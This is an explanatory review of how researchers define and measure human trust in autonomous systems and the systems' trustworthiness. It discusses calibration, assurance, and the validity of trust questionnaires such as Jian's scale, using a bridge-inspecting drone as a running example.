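# Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems

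## What trust, trustworthiness and assurance mean

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a warehouse robot, is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction at the time. People who work with such a system have to decide how much to depend on it, and both trust and trustworthiness matter to that decision. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system, in a stated use, does what it should and avoids doing what it should not. Engineers measure it with tests and records of use. Neither measurement can replace the other, because trust is a person's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the system.

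A drone inspecting a road bridge plans its own route, decides which joints to photograph up close, and produces a list of cracks. A supervisor uses the list to decide whether to approve the bridge or send a climber to check it again. If the drone finds nearly all the cracks and she relies on its list, the inspection is quick and the bridge is safe. If the drone is poor at the job and she doesn't use it, the company has wasted the money it spent on the drone, but she has judged the drone correctly.

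Suppose, though, that the drone overlooks cracks in shaded joints and she signs off anyway, so a damaged bridge stays open to traffic. This is over-trust, because she trusts the drone more than its trustworthiness warrants. Under-trust is the reverse. If the drone is very good but she still sends a climber to every joint, the company pays for two inspections and a person hangs from a rope to find what the drone had already found. Under-trust is easier to miss because it usually doesn't cause an accident.

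People have trusted automation both too much and too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that many later studies follow, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. They call inappropriate reliance like the crew's "misuse" and the rejection of automation's capabilities "disuse".

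### Two definitions of trust

According to Lee and See, the most widely used definition of trust between people comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, and it holds whether or not the first can monitor or control the other.

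Trust differs from predictability because it involves accepting vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they hesitate to report bad news. A drone that misses every crack in wet concrete is also predictable. Its supervisor can plan around this flaw, but she would not risk a bridge's safety on its inspection in the rain.

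Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be automation, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer's definition uses "willingness" instead of "attitude". Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, find that this division runs across the literature, with researchers who study trust between people commonly writing of willingness and those who study automation writing of attitude. The difference matters for measurement because the two terms belong to different stages of a model that Lee and See borrow from social psychology. In that model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer's willingness falls at the intention stage, one step closer to behaviour than attitude. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and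 reliance as a behaviour, namely the observable act of using a system or following its output.

People's use of a system may not match their trust in it. The supervisor may trust the drone but leave it in the van because setting it up takes longer than the climb, or distrust it but fly it every day because her employer insists. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. There is also some experimental evidence of this mismatch. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke on an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability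 but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. People's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about their trust until the researcher has ruled out other reasons for it.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three attributes of the party on the receiving end:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets the party have influence in some specific domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
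- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not qualify, since a party can be consistently selfish.

The three can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues add a fourth variable, the trusting person's propensity, which is a stable readiness to trust others in general. It matters most before that person has any information about the particular party.

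In this model the three attributes are factors of *perceived* trustworthiness, a person's judgement of how trustworthy the other party is. This judgement can be wrong, and it is distinct from trust itself. Two supervisors can rate the drone's ability identically, but the one with the lower propensity to trust may be less willing to depend on it. So a questionnaire with the question "how capable is this system?" measures something different from one with the question "would you let it decide?", even if both have "trust" in their titles.

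Lee and See adapt the three attributes to machines, matching performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

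The first match is close, but the last, between benevolence and purpose, is rather loose. Benevolence in a person is goodwill toward the one who trusts, whereas purpose concerns the designer's intention, which can conflict with the user's interest. The idea of purpose does cover cases such as a drone built to find cracks in concrete but now used to inspect steel cables. Its record on concrete may be excellent, but the supervisor can infer little from that record about how well it will inspect cables.

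Lee and See also draw on earlier research to argue that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. A supervisor who knows only the drone's record cannot interpret a bad miss. If she also knows that the detection software needs light from the side, she can tell whether a cloudy morning or a general fault caused the miss.

### How well trust fits the system

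Lee and See divide the question of whether a person trusts a system the right amount into calibration, resolution and specificity. Each compares the person's trust with what the system can do, so it helps to measure both on the same scale. Here, capability is the share of cracks the drone finds, and trust is the share the supervisor expects it to find.

Calibration is the correspondence between the two levels. If the drone finds 80 of every 100 cracks and the supervisor expects 80, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 95 she over-trusts it, and if she expects 50 she under-trusts it. (Trust calibration in this sense is different from confidence calibration, the match between the probability a system states for its output and how often such outputs are right.)

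Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the company owns three drones that find 95, 75 and 50 per cent of cracks, and the supervisor expects them to find 76, 74 and 70 per cent respectively. Both sets average 73.3, so her trust looks perfectly calibrated over the whole fleet. But the drones differ by up to 45 percentage points and her expectations by only 6, so she would treat a drone that misses half the cracks almost like one that misses one in twenty. A study that compares only average trust with average performance would not detect this.

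Specificity has a functional and a temporal form. Functional specificity means that a person trusts particular functions rather than the machine as a whole. If the drone holds its route on 99 per cent of flights but finds only 80 per cent of cracks, a supervisor who expects 90 per cent from both functions has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust follows the machine's capability as it changes. Suppose a dirty lens cuts detection from 90 per cent to 60 for two days in a month of thirty. A supervisor with high temporal specificity lowers their expectation to about 60 and raises it again when someone cleans the lens, while one with low temporal specificity keeps expecting the month's average of 88.

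Trust and trustworthiness are seldom measured on the same scale. There is no agreed way to convert a 5 on a seven-point questionnaire to a detection rate, so a researcher who reports over-trust must have either chosen a conversion or looked at reliance instead. The usual standard for reliance is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The literature has mixed trust and reliance from early on. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one early definition of trust calibration that relates user *reliance* to system reliability, and another from the same period that relates a person's *trust* to the automation's capability. They conclude that the field still has no single definition of appropriate trust.

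*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) argues that trust in AI is always trust that some contract will hold. A contract is any explicit or implicit commitment about behaviour in a given context, such as accuracy or privacy. The paper gives the example of a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. A drone that labels 90 per cent of concrete joints correctly and 10 per cent of steel ones, for instance, would score 50 per cent on an equal mix. A supervisor who knows the pattern can depend on the drone for concrete. She trusts her own ability to tell the good cases from the bad, which she could not do from the overall accuracy figure alone.

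Jacovi and Miller also separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Mehrotra and colleagues define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, and add that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose the supervisor expects 80 per cent because she likes the manufacturer's logo, and the drone does find 80 per cent. Her trust is calibrated by luck, and if a software update then halves the detection rate, her expectation will not change. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by changing the system's trustworthiness and seeing whether trust changes too. A single measurement of trust and performance cannot show whether one depends on the other. Jacovi and Miller name two sources of warranted trust, the system's observable reasoning and its external behaviour, and a logo is neither. They also hold that trust requires risk, meaning that the person must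 see a bad outcome as both possible and undesirable. An experiment whose participants have nothing to lose may therefore not measure trust.

### "Trusted" in computer security

In computer security, "trusted" has a different meaning. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules about who may do what with a system. Calling a component trusted means that other things depend on it, not that it deserves trust, and the fewer such components a design has, the better. The standard example is the trusted computing base, which *Attributes and Dimensions of Trust in Secure Systems* (Bradbury, Prince and colleagues, 2022) describes as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on". Another is the root of trust, often a chip that checks a device's software as it starts. If that chip turns out to be compromised, all the evidence it has produced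 becomes worthless.

In this sense, the drone becomes a trusted system once the supervisor signs off on its list without another check. The safety of the bridge then depends on the drone, whatever she feels about it and whether or not it deserves to be relied on.

Bradbury and colleagues argue that security researchers confuse what an assessor measures with what the assessor concludes, and they propose separate terms for each. The assessor measures *trustiness*, how far the system's attributes meet the assessor's expectations, and *trustworthiness*, which they define as the uncertainty in the measurement of trustiness. The assessor then labels the system *trusted* or *trustworthy* when the corresponding measurement passes a threshold. Bradbury and colleagues compare trustiness to the mean of a distribution and trustworthiness to its variance. For example, if one drone has found 9 of 10 test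 cracks and another 900 of 1,000, both have a trustiness of about 0.9, but the standard error is roughly 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

No measurement or label, on their account, applies to a system as a whole. Each belongs to an attribute, and they list seven:

- identity (is this the system it claims to be?)
- behaviour (does it do what it should?)
- limitation (does it refrain from what it should not do?)
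- execution (is the expected software running?)
- correctness (did the developers implement it properly?)
- data
- environment

The distinction between behaviour and correctness matters because an incorrect system can behave well for a time. For example, a server with a memory leak behaves normally until it runs out of memory and crashes.

Each piece of evidence also has a scope and a time. Its scope can be no source, the assessor alone, several parties or every party in the system. Its time can be "assumed", meaning that nobody collects evidence, or it can be a single test, periodic samples or continual monitoring. Bradbury and colleagues apply the scheme to a network in which small devices hand computing tasks to more powerful machines nearby. The evidence on behaviour comes from one device at a time, in periodic samples. The evidence on correctness is global in scope but comes from a single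 round of experiments. There is no evidence on limitation or execution, both of which the designers assumed. It would therefore mislead readers to call this network "trusted" without saying what it is trusted for. A label should also carry a date and preferably an expiry.

In the same network, a machine counts as trusted if its trustiness, a number from 0 to 1, is no more than 0.25 below the best score in the network. A machine therefore needs at least 0.65 when the best score is 0.9, but only 0.25 when the best score is 0.5. The word "trusted" means something quite different in these two cases, even if the measurement is sound in both.

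The paper's separation of label from measurement is worth keeping, but its vocabulary is harder to recommend. Read literally, a system is "trustworthy" when the uncertainty about it is high, so the reader has to reverse the scale. The paper's table also classes a system that an assessor expects to misbehave reliably as distrusted but trustworthy, which hardly anyone outside the paper would say. The paper treats both labels as the assessor's value judgements, whereas trustworthiness in the ordinary engineering sense rests on facts that don't depend on the assessor, such as how many cracks the drone finds.

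### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

The engineering sense has its clearest statement in Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit that works on security and science policy. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
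2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people it is meant to work with dependably do employ it correctly.

The last condition is unusual, and Tate illustrates it with a self-driving car that needs its operator to take decisive action suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time. He also cites software that helps doctors read medical images. In controlled experiments it improved their detection of cancers, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients had worse outcomes. Researchers have attributed the difference to a laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the problem, and testing it with doctors in a laboratory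 apparently did not either.

This condition complicates calibration because it makes trustworthiness depend partly on the trust being compared with it. If supervisors habitually over-trust the drone, they employ it incorrectly, which by Tate's definition makes the drone less trustworthy. For measurement, it seems cleaner to compare a person's trust with the first two conditions, which describe the system in a stated use, and to treat correct employment as a property of the person and the machine together.

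Tate then distinguishes three descriptions that people often confuse. The drone is *trustworthy* if it meets the conditions. It is *trusted* if its supervisor is prepared to depend on it. It is *assured* when the relevant authority, here perhaps the agency responsible for the bridge, has enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. Assurance depends on whose confidence matters, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much the evidence justifies.

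A system can easily have one of trust, trustworthiness and assurance without another. A new drone with only a dozen flights on record may be trustworthy, but nobody can yet show it. Tate compares this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. Trust without assurance is just as common. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured the public. Assurance doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either, since justified confidence can still be mistaken. The usual way to justify confidence is an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Because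 each audience needs its own argument, Tate denies that designers can "build in" trust.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object that people can rely on machines but not trust them. Someone may rely on a shelf to hold books, but the shelf does not betray them if it collapses. On this view, trust requires a partner who can care about the person depending on them and answer for a failure. Mehrotra and colleagues quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who describes appropriate trust as "reasonable reliance on another's goodwill, competence, and reliability". A drone may be competent and reliable, but it has no goodwill.

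One answer is that people treat machines as social partners anyway. The evidence shows that people act as if they trusted machines, but a philosopher can accept it and still reply that they are making a mistake. Li and colleagues review experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices and behaved generously toward computers in economic games. The definition by Mayer and colleagues seems to allow for this, since it covers any party "who is perceived to act and react with volition", and Jacovi and Miller restrict their account to automation to which the user attributes intent.

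Measuring trust does not require a richer notion of trust that depends on the system having a will. Lee and See's definition requires that a person expect the system to further their goals, be uncertain whether it will, and have something to lose. A drone's supervisor can meet all three conditions, and a researcher can check each one without settling whether the drone has a will. Calling the result "reliance attitude" instead of trust would not change the measurements.

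The thinner notion of trust works less well for benevolence and integrity. People will answer a questionnaire that asks whether the drone is honest or has the supervisor's interests at heart, but nothing in the drone can be compared with their answers, so over-trust and under-trust have no clear meaning for these items. They make more sense when the questions are about the manufacturer. Jacovi and Miller move in this direction when they choose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Trust in machines can therefore still be measured despite the objection, but the objection is a good reason to be suspicious of scales that take their items wholesale from research on trust between people.

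Li and colleagues sort measures of people's trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological indicators. The table lists these measures and the judgements behind them beside the system's attributes.

| Side | Attribute | In the drone example | Source of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Propensity to trust | How readily the supervisor trusts before she knows this drone | Mayer and colleagues |
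| Human | Perceived trustworthiness | Her judgement of its performance, process and purpose | Lee and See |
| Human | Trust | Her attitude that it will help her keep the bridge safe | Lee and See |
| Human | Reliance | Whether she signs off on its list or sends a climber | Lee and See |
| Human | Physiological indicators | Her skin conductance or brain activity while it flies | Li and colleagues |
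| System | Behaviour | The share of cracks it finds | Bradbury and colleagues |
| System | Limitation | Whether it keeps out of the traffic | Bradbury and colleagues |
| System | Identity and execution | Whether this is the right drone, running the approved software | Bradbury and colleagues |
| System | Correctness | Whether the developers implemented the software properly | Bradbury and colleagues |
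| System | Data and environment | Whether its images are accurate, and the wind and light suitable | Bradbury and colleagues |
| Both together | Correct employment | Whether supervisors dependably use it as intended | Tate |

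## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a system

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it, and most researchers do. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use a questionnaire. Questionnaires are easy to run and fit into almost any experiment. Finding out what the resulting number measures takes much more work, which researchers have often skipped.

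### How researchers build and check a scale

A trust scale is a set of statements or questions, called items, with a fixed range of answers. The supervisor of the bridge-inspecting drone might read "I am confident in the drone" and mark a number from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researcher averages her answers into a score. Several items usually measure trust better than one because the wording of each item also brings in something besides trust. The word "dependable" may make her think of the battery, and "confident" may make her think of her own training. If these other influences differ from item to item, averaging reduces their effect on the score.

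The first check on a scale is its internal consistency, the degree to which answers to its items rise and fall together across people. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. When all items vary equally, its formula is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. Researchers commonly call anything above 0.8 good, so a long scale can pass with items that are only loosely related.

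A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. Suppose twelve items fall into two sets of six, and each item correlates at 0.6 with the others in its set and at zero with those in the other set. The average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82, although the scale measures two unrelated things.

Researchers study a questionnaire's factor structure, which is the number of underlying variables (factors) needed to explain the correlations between answers to its items, and which items belong to each factor. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states a model in advance, such as "one factor drives all twelve items", and compares the correlations it implies with those in the data. Three indices of fit are common. The SRMR is the typical gap between the implied and observed correlations. The RMSEA is a measure of misfit that penalises needlessly complicated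 models, and the CFI compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. A model that fits well has a low SRMR and RMSEA and a CFI close to 1.

Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure, is harder to establish. Answers to twelve questions about how much the supervisor likes the look of the drone would correlate strongly with each other but reveal little about trust. Researchers therefore check whether scores correlate strongly with measures of similar things, correlate weakly with measures of different things, and differ between situations in which trust should differ.

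### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues introduced the most widely used published scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory that became a journal article in 2000. They collected words that people connect with trust, grouped them statistically and derived 12 statements from the groups. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable".

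Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. To get a single score, the researcher subtracts each distrust answer from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then averages all twelve numbers. This step assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues had some reason to assume this, since trust and distrust ratings in their data correlated at −0.95 to −0.96.

The scale is less well supported than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, note that the original participants rated words, whereas the finished scale uses statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust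 in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale is skewed toward positive ratings. The skew may matter little when someone compares two drones with the same form, but a manufacturer who presents an average of 5 as proof that people trust its product could overstate their trust.

Researchers also rewrite the items to suit their own systems, for example by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this. Researchers rarely check the altered scale again, although changing only the name of a technology can affect how people rate it.

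### Trust and distrust as separate scores

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale in a pre-registered experiment, putting their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting data. They recruited 1,500 US residents online and kept 1,485 after removing faulty responses. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. The good car drove through a city without incident, while the bad one appeared not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the scale after each video, which produced 2,970 sets of answers.

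The single-factor model missed the cutoff on all three fit indices, with an RMSEA of 0.157 (limit 0.06), an SRMR of 0.085 (limit 0.08) and a CFI of 0.887 (minimum 0.95). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust met the cutoffs for SRMR (0.051) and CFI (0.952), but its RMSEA of 0.103 was still well above the limit. The two-factor model therefore fits clearly better than the single-factor model, but these results do not show that it describes the answers well.

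Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the near-perfect correlation in the original study. This probably still overstates the relationship, because it pools people who watched good systems with people who watched bad ones, and a bad system lowers trust and raises distrust in nearly everyone. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation was only about −0.46, based on a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations.

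Researchers should therefore average the five distrust items without reversing them, average the seven trust items separately, and report both numbers. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against an overall score. The invented ratings below, from three supervisors of the same drone, show what such a score can hide.

| Supervisor | Average of 7 trust items | Average of 5 distrust items | Distrust after reversal | Overall score |
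|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Carla | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all score 4.5 on a questionnaire about their trust in a drone, but for different reasons. Ana has flown it for a year and has seen it find hairline cracks in concrete and overlook frayed steel cables, so she has strong grounds for both trust and distrust. Ben started on Monday and has no grounds for either. Carla mildly approves of the drone. Ben needs experience with it and Ana needs a better cable detector, but a manager who sees only the scores would treat them alike.

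Ana's answers look contradictory only because the questionnaire asks about the drone as a whole. If it asked about concrete and cables separately, she might report high trust and low distrust for one and the reverse for the other. Trust and distrust may therefore seem more independent than they are, partly because one question covers a machine with several functions. Scharowski and colleagues give a similar example of someone who lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references. They consider high trust together with high distrust the most desirable of the four possible combinations.

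A more serious objection is that all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can split a scale into two factors even if people's answers reflect a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that theory supports the distinction, and that trust and distrust relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust.

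The evidence from emotion that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is weaker than it looks, because some people give high ratings to whatever a form asks them. This habit would strengthen the link between positive feelings and trust and weaken the opposing link between positive feelings and distrust, which is the pattern in the data. It would also strengthen the link between negative feelings and distrust and weaken the opposing link between negative feelings and trust. A better test would use positively and negatively worded items for both attitudes, or check whether distrust predicts behaviour that trust does not. Until researchers settle the question, it makes sense to report separate scores for trust and distrust, because readers can combine two scores but cannot recover them from an average.

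### Other scales

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed measures of trust in automation and found 16 kinds of self-report. The most common was the custom questionnaire, which researchers write for their own study, often as a single item such as "how much do you trust this system?". Kohn and colleagues suspect that some researchers don't know about the published scales and that others find them inadequate. Results from custom questionnaires are difficult to compare with those of other studies.

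The main published alternatives differ in length and, more importantly, in what they ask about.

| Scale | Items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' scale | 12 | Trust and distrust |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | Understanding of the system; its performance |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 16 | Performance; moral qualities |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | 25 | Understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment, faith |
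| Trust in Automation scale | 19 | Reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, developers' intentions, trust |
| Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction | 40, or 14 in a short form | How much of the time the robot meets given criteria |
| Lee and Moray's trust scale | 4 | Predictability, dependability, faith, trust |

Kohn and colleagues match each scale to a part of Mayer's model of trust. They class TOAST as a measure of perceived trustworthiness only, since its items cover whether the user understands the system and whether it performs well. Most of the other scales mix perceived trustworthiness with trust itself. Averaging all the items on a mixed scale causes the same problem as combining trust and distrust into one score. A supervisor who is fond of the drone but has little faith in its competence could get the same average as one who feels moderately about both.

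The MDMT, a scale designed for robots, includes moral qualities, which many people think a machine cannot have. The other scales mostly do not address this difficulty, but the MDMT lets respondents decline any item that does not apply. The supervisor therefore does not have to decide whether a drone is sincere. However, two people's averages may then rest on different items. If she answers only the performance questions and a colleague answers everything, the difference between their scores partly reflects their views on whether machines have morals.

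*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, describes the number of constructs, models and questionnaires, with "highly variable validation", as a significant challenge for the field. The questionnaires in the table overlap, for example. The Human-Computer Trust questionnaire separates competence from reliability, the Trust in Automation scale combines them, and TOAST refers to performance. If one study finds that explanations raise "competence" and another finds that they have no effect on "performance", the findings may conflict, or the studies may only be using different terms.

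Given this variety, Kohn and colleagues decline to name a best scale. They advise researchers to decide first whether they want to measure perceived trustworthiness, the trust attitude or a general propensity to trust, and how often they need to measure it. They accept a single item for frequent measurement if researchers take it from an established scale and cite it. This advice seems reasonable. TOAST is a sensible choice for studying how well the supervisor's judgement fits the drone's performance. Jian's scale, with separate scores for trust and distrust, is better for studying whether she has doubts alongside her trust, since few of the other scales measure distrust.

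### Turning a score into a verdict

People who use these scales outside research want to know whether a score is good. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire separate from the 25-item one in the table. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. Two items concern the system's competence, two the risk of using it, three its benevolence, and two the laws and regulations that protect its users. The researcher reverses the risk answers by subtracting them from 6, then averages all nine.

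The study borrows its method from usability research, where an earlier team asked people to rate products on a numerical scale and with words such as "poor" and "excellent", then matched the scores to the words. Beltrão and colleagues showed short videos about two uses of facial recognition. The first sample of 711 people watched a video about police use, and the second sample of 227 watched one about payments. Participants completed the trust scale and then chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

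In the smaller sample, some neighbouring descriptions corresponded to scores that did not differ significantly. The researchers merged such descriptions until they had four groups whose average scores differed significantly in both samples.

| Merged group | Average score, police use | Average score, payments |
|---|---|---|
| I completely do not trust it | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| I am not sure if I trust it | 2.79 | 2.81 |
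| I trust it moderately | 3.12 | 3.11 |
| I trust it completely | 3.68 | 3.67 |

They then calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the true average) for each group. The cut-off between two groups lies halfway between the top of the lower interval and the bottom of the higher one. In the police sample, the lowest group's interval ended at 2.11 and the next began at 2.75, so the cut-off was 2.43. Across both samples, the cut-offs were 2.51, 2.96 and 3.38.

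Beltrão and colleagues wanted a wider middle band to allow for differences in context, so they set the final cutoffs at the upper end of the lowest group's interval and the lower end of the highest group's, rather than at these midpoints. After rounding, a score of 2.30 or less counts as under-trust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or more as over-trust. They treat the top band as possible over-trust because they think people should usually have moderate rather than maximum trust in a technology. Someone who reports complete trust may have stopped looking for faults.

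That is a sensible warning, but we cannot tell from the cut-offs whether anyone over-trusts a system, because that depends on the system's trustworthiness, which the study did not measure for either technology. The bands only compare people's answers on nine items with their own description of their trust. A score of 3.8 falls in the over-trust band whether a payment system misidentifies one customer in a million or one in fifty. Beltrão and colleagues cite Lee and See's concept of resolution in support of the bands, but resolution is about whether trust changes as capability changes, and neither sample saw a system at more than one level of capability.

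The bands also sort individuals poorly. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a group's average, so it narrows as the group grows, even though individual scores stay just as spread out. If scores within each group in the police sample are roughly bell-shaped, the published standard errors imply that more than four in ten people in the "I trust it completely" group score below 3.61 and so count as having adequate trust. About one in six in the "moderately" group would fall in the over-trust band.

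The middle band is also very easy to reach. A person who answers 3 to everything, perhaps out of boredom, scores 3.0 and is classed as having "adequate" trust. A person who gives the system the highest score for both competence and risk, 3 for benevolence and 2 for legal protections is classed the same way, with an average of 2.8 after the risk answers are reversed. Beltrão and colleagues notice that scores cluster around the midpoint and wonder whether this reflects moderate trust or disengagement. They describe the bands as a starting point for reflection rather than a norm and warn against generalising from two similar technologies. Within those limits, the bands may be useful for deciding which users to interview, but a regulator should not accept them as evidence that users trust a system appropriately.

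### What moves the scores

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) combined 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Differences between groups were measured with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Across all factors, g was 0.48, a medium effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25, close to that of Scharowski's participants, this is a difference of 0.6 points.

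Features of the automation had an average effect of 0.53 and features of the human user 0.49. The correlations differ more, at 0.41 for automation and 0.16 for the user. Squaring these shows that automation features account for about 17 per cent of the variation in trust and user features for under 3 per cent. Both the effects and the correlations suggest that trust depends at least as much on the machine as on the person, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to calibrate it. But they come from largely different kinds of study, so the low correlation for users is not enough to conclude that the user's character hardly matters. There were too few studies of the environment, such as the difficulty of the task, to calculate an effect.

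In the validation of Jian's scale, the good and bad chatbots received average trust scores of 4.57 and 2.00, a difference of about two standard deviations. For the cars, the difference was about 1.6 standard deviations. Both differences are more than three times the average effect in the meta-analysis. The experiment showed that the scale can distinguish a flawless system from an extremely bad one. It gives less assurance that the scale would detect the smaller differences engineers usually care about, such as between a drone that finds 80 per cent of cracks and one that finds 85.

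*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 338 works on trust between people that pools questionnaires with behavioural measures. In experiments, only two factors had a significant effect. A good reputation raised perceived trustworthiness by 0.37 standard deviations, and closeness between the two people raised it by 0.22. In correlational studies, perceived trustworthiness correlated with the characteristics of the person being trusted (0.34), the two people's shared context (0.28) and the characteristics of the person who trusts (0.27).

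These figures should not be applied to machines without further evidence, but one discrepancy is a useful warning. In correlational studies, membership of the same group correlated with perceived trustworthiness at 0.57, while in experiments its effect was only 0.21 standard deviations and not significant. Hancock and colleagues call the difference surprising. One possible explanation is that in many correlational studies the same person answers both sets of questions, and someone who likes a colleague will tend to rate everything about them highly. A survey in which drone users rate both the drone's "transparency" and their trust in it would have the same problem. Changing how much the drone explains to a randomly chosen half of its users would be a more reliable test of whether transparency affects trust.

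### What a score leaves out

Participants in both the validation of Jian's scale and the study of cut-offs watched videos. None of them depended on the system or had anything to lose, so they may have judged how trustworthy it would be for other people rather than trusted it themselves. The scores also seem to contain little information about the stakes. The bad car and the bad chatbot received almost the same distrust ratings, 4.95 and 4.81, although participants rated the risk of the car scenario at 89 out of 100 and the chatbot scenario at 46. Anyone using these scores to decide where a warning is most urgent would have to ask about risk separately.

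Most questionnaires also record trust only once, usually after the task, when people no longer remember exactly what happened. If two supervisors rated their trust in the drone out of 100 after each of three flights, the first might give 90, 75 and 60, and the second 30, 45 and 60. A single questionnaire at the end of the day would record 60 for both, even though the first supervisor is losing trust and the second is gaining it. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal to measure the "area under the trust curve", which uses frequent short ratings and compares them with the system's reliability over the same period. But frequent questions interrupt the work, and a supervisor who has to rate her trust every two minutes may monitor the drone more closely than she otherwise would.

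Researchers cannot compare most of these scores directly with a system's performance. The Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction is a partial exception because its answers are percentages of time. Researchers can compare the answers about performance with test results, but it is hard to see what test would measure how much of the time a robot has a certain attitude.

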